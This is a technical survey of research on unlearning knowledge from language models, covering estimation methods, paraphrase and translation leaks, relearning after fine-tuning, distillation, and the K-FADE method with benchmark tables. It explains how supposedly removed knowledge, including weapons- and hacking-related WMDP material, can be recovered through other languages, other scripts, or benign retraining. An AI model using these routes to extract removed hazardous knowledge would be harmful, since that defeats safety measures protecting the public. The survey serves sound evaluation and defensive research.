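In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to make the rare event more likely. They monitor the effective sample size during training, and if the importance weights become too unequal, they strengthen a penalty on departures from the original model. Their method doesn't require examples of the event, which would be hard to find if it happens once in a billion samples.

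Tests on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2 covered more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples from GPT-2's altered copy, 95 per cent of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. This is precise enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not from one in ten million.

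*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates a different quantity, the probability that a random prompt makes a given token the model's top choice. Its method breaks this rare event into a series of more common ones. If the token's logit has to pass eight thresholds, and a tenth of the remaining cases pass each one, the probability is 10⁻⁸. The method searches the model's internal activations instead of prompts.

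On transformers of one, two and four layers, the newer estimator was generally less biased than the best earlier method, which tended to overestimate. However, the earlier method scored better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily. An operator checking a removal may prefer overestimates, because they cause unnecessary work while underestimates let leaks through. These three studies tested ordinary or safety-trained models, and it is not yet known how well their estimators measure what unlearning leaves behind.

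### Paraphrases and translations

If the excluded set misses an equivalent answer, renormalising raises that answer's probability, as it did with the spelling "Kurrachee". Training can have the same effect on whole sentences.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU. The original model's answer was that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with NPO, its answer was that she mainly writes in English. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a word-overlap score fell from 1.00 to 0.20, so the unlearning appears successful by both measures even though the new answer still contains the fact.

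In what Li and colleagues call the squeezing effect, probability moves from the suppressed answer to the most likely alternatives, which are often paraphrases. NPO can make the effect worse than exact renormalising would, because NPO favours the most likely alternatives. *ReLearn* (2025) found a similar shift in Llama 2, where the second-ranked token became the first after NPO. In a Gemma model that had put nearly all its probability on one token, the probability spread over random tokens instead.

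To counter the squeezing effect, Li and colleagues also train against the tokens or whole replies that the model is most confident about. They report that this balances forgetting and retention better than earlier methods on three benchmarks. However, the alternatives the model is confident about may not be paraphrases of the removed answer. In the birthplace example, this training would also lower the probability of Lahore, which the operator never asked to remove.

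A separate problem is that the projection changes the answer distribution for one prompt but may leave the distributions for its paraphrases and translations unchanged. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested paraphrased questions from RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, and found that using only the original questions considerably overestimates unlearning. The scores for PURGE and Unilogit on RWKU may therefore be too favourable.

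Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested 174 combinations of language and script. They taught models facts in one language, mostly about invented people, and then unlearned those facts in the same language. To compare methods fairly, they stopped each one when it had removed about 95 per cent of what the model had learned there. They measured removal by the likelihood of the correct answer:

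removal = (before − after) / (before − retrained).

The table gives percentages averaged over three model families. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the texts it is meant to forget.

| | SimNPO | Gradient ascent + retain training | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in the original language | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.2 |
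| Removal, question translated | 91.0 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Removal, question and answer translated | 81.8 | 110.5 | 63.5 |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0 | 71.1 | 18.0 |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2 | 26.2 | 75.4 |

After RMU, the average removal fell to 63.5 per cent when both question and answer were in another language. Teaching a fact had raised the likelihood of the correct answer by 0.82 in the original language but only by 0.09 on average in the others, so the access left after removal is often a large share of a small gain. Removal by gradient ascent exceeds 100 per cent because the method pushed the likelihood of the correct answers below the retrained model's level.

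Unlearning a fact in one script may not remove it in another, even within the same language. In one example, researchers unlearned a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The likelihood of the correct answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in the usual Hindi script. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer depends on shared scripts and language families, and on how much of each language was in the pretraining data. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that forgetting may transfer better in one direction between two languages than in the other.

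Unlearning facts in every language would leave them less accessible, but Skow and colleagues found that it also did more damage to retained facts and text generation. They therefore chose a few languages whose internal representations best matched those of the rest. This reduced the average access to unlearned facts left in the other languages by 7.8 to 27.3 per cent compared with choosing languages uniformly.

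### Knowledge left in the weights

Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same outputs, so a model could match the target distribution exactly on every tested prompt and still contain the knowledge. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test for what remains. They chose sets of facts in which knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. After unlearning all of them, they retrained the model on some of the facts and measured its accuracy on the rest, which should have stayed low if the information was gone.

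The researchers tested unlearning on four datasets. On three of them, the models had learned the facts during pretraining, and no unlearning method came close to halving the accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining. The fourth dataset consisted of random birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. It originally listed some names twice with different birthdays. After correcting this error and rerunning the experiment, they could no longer recover the birthdays, so unlearning seemed to have worked on that dataset.

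The correction affects how to read other benchmarks such as TOFU, which also tests invented facts that a model learns by fine-tuning. Such facts may be easier to remove than those from pretraining. Deeb and Roger's evidence for this comes from a single dataset, and they don't know whether the facts were easier to remove because they were invented or because the model learned them late. If retraining fails to recover facts, that shows only that this particular retraining didn't work. After Deeb and Roger trained birthdays into one set of layers and applied gradient ascent to different layers, they could still recover the birthdays.

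Further training can restore removed knowledge even when the training texts are about a different subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on texts with sentence structure similar to the forgotten texts consistently restored more than training on texts about the forgotten topic. Results from three methods of detecting the recovered information had correlations above 0.99. A company that lets customers fine-tune an unlearned model therefore can't rely on blocking training data about the removed topic.

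Distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs, is a possible remedy. Bruce Lee and colleagues tested it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They first took a network with the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate a model that had never learned it. Its outputs changed, but a little further training brought the knowledge back. They then trained a randomly initialised network on the outputs of a model that had been through unlearning. The new network took on the wanted behaviour without the knowledge still hidden in that model.

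The fresh network learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so knowledge that doesn't appear in those outputs has no direct way to pass to it. For the same reason, distillation can't fix the leaks described in the previous sections. If the unlearned model still gives a removed answer with probability 0.001, a perfect copy does too. Training a large network from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues developed a version that uses less. It adds noise to the unlearned model's weights and then trains the noisy copy. More noise makes the removal harder to reverse but requires more training.

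### Damage to other answers

For a prompt that never leads to an excluded answer, the renormalised distribution is the same as the original. A trained network can't change prompts so selectively because all of them share the same weights. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, try to limit the damage with a method called K-FADE, which chooses changes to the weights that have little effect on the retain set. For a small change δ in the weights, the average KL divergence between the original and updated outputs is approximately

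½ δᵀGδ,

where the matrix G describes how sensitive the outputs on the retain set are to each weight and each pair of weights. Let g be the direction that lowers the probability of the forget set fastest. For a fixed divergence on the retain set, the most effective small change is proportional to G⁻¹g.

Suppose a network has two weights that affect the forget set equally, so g = (1, 1), but the retained outputs are 100 times as sensitive to the first. If the two weights don't interact, the best change is proportional to (0.01, 1), which moves the second weight 100 times as far. For a real network, G would have too many entries to store, so McKinney and colleagues use an approximation that treats each layer separately.

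The tests used Zephyr-7B and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons and hacking, where guessing gives about 25 per cent. ELM, another unlearning method, trains the model to respond as if it lacked the knowledge. The measure of side effects was the average KL divergence per token from the original model on replies to 30,000 general instructions.

| Method | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | General knowledge (%) | Fluency (out of 10) | KL per token |
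|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods removed about the same amount and left general knowledge scores nearly the same. They differed more in KL divergence, and K-FADE changed the replies least by that measure.

An average divergence doesn't show where the damage occurs. ELM changed nearly all replies a little and made the model worse at programming, and simple C programs led to irrelevant replies. RMU and K-FADE left most replies closer to the original but produced gibberish on a few subjects, including viruses and hacking. McKinney and colleagues recommend reading the replies with the highest divergence, which reveal side effects that don't show up in the benchmark scores.

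Tests of data deletion compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. To measure forget quality, TOFU divides the average probability of several wrong answers to each question by the probability of the correct one, adjusting for length. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios between the two models. Forget quality is the p-value, which is close to 1 when the test finds no difference. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B when the forget set contained 10 per cent of the authors. The last three columns measure word overlap with the correct answers.

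| Method | Forget quality | Overall usefulness | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

K-FADE came much closer to the retrained model on forget quality than SimNPO did, and its overall usefulness was only slightly below the retrained model's. But it scored 0.52 on the retained authors, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. The damage was greatest for the people most similar to the forgotten ones, and it barely shows in the overall usefulness score.

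The forget quality test does not match ratios by question, so two models can differ on many questions and still have similar distributions of ratios. The ratio also covers only a few chosen answers, so it can miss the kind of trace that class membership inference finds in image classifiers.

Further training also weakens K-FADE's unlearning, but an operator can save the change K-FADE made to the weights and add it again later. McKinney and colleagues found that this often restored the unlearning in a fine-tuned model, and that it worked better than reapplying the changes made by other methods. This approach suits a company that controls the weights and offers customers fine-tuning as a service, but it can't protect a model whose weights are public.
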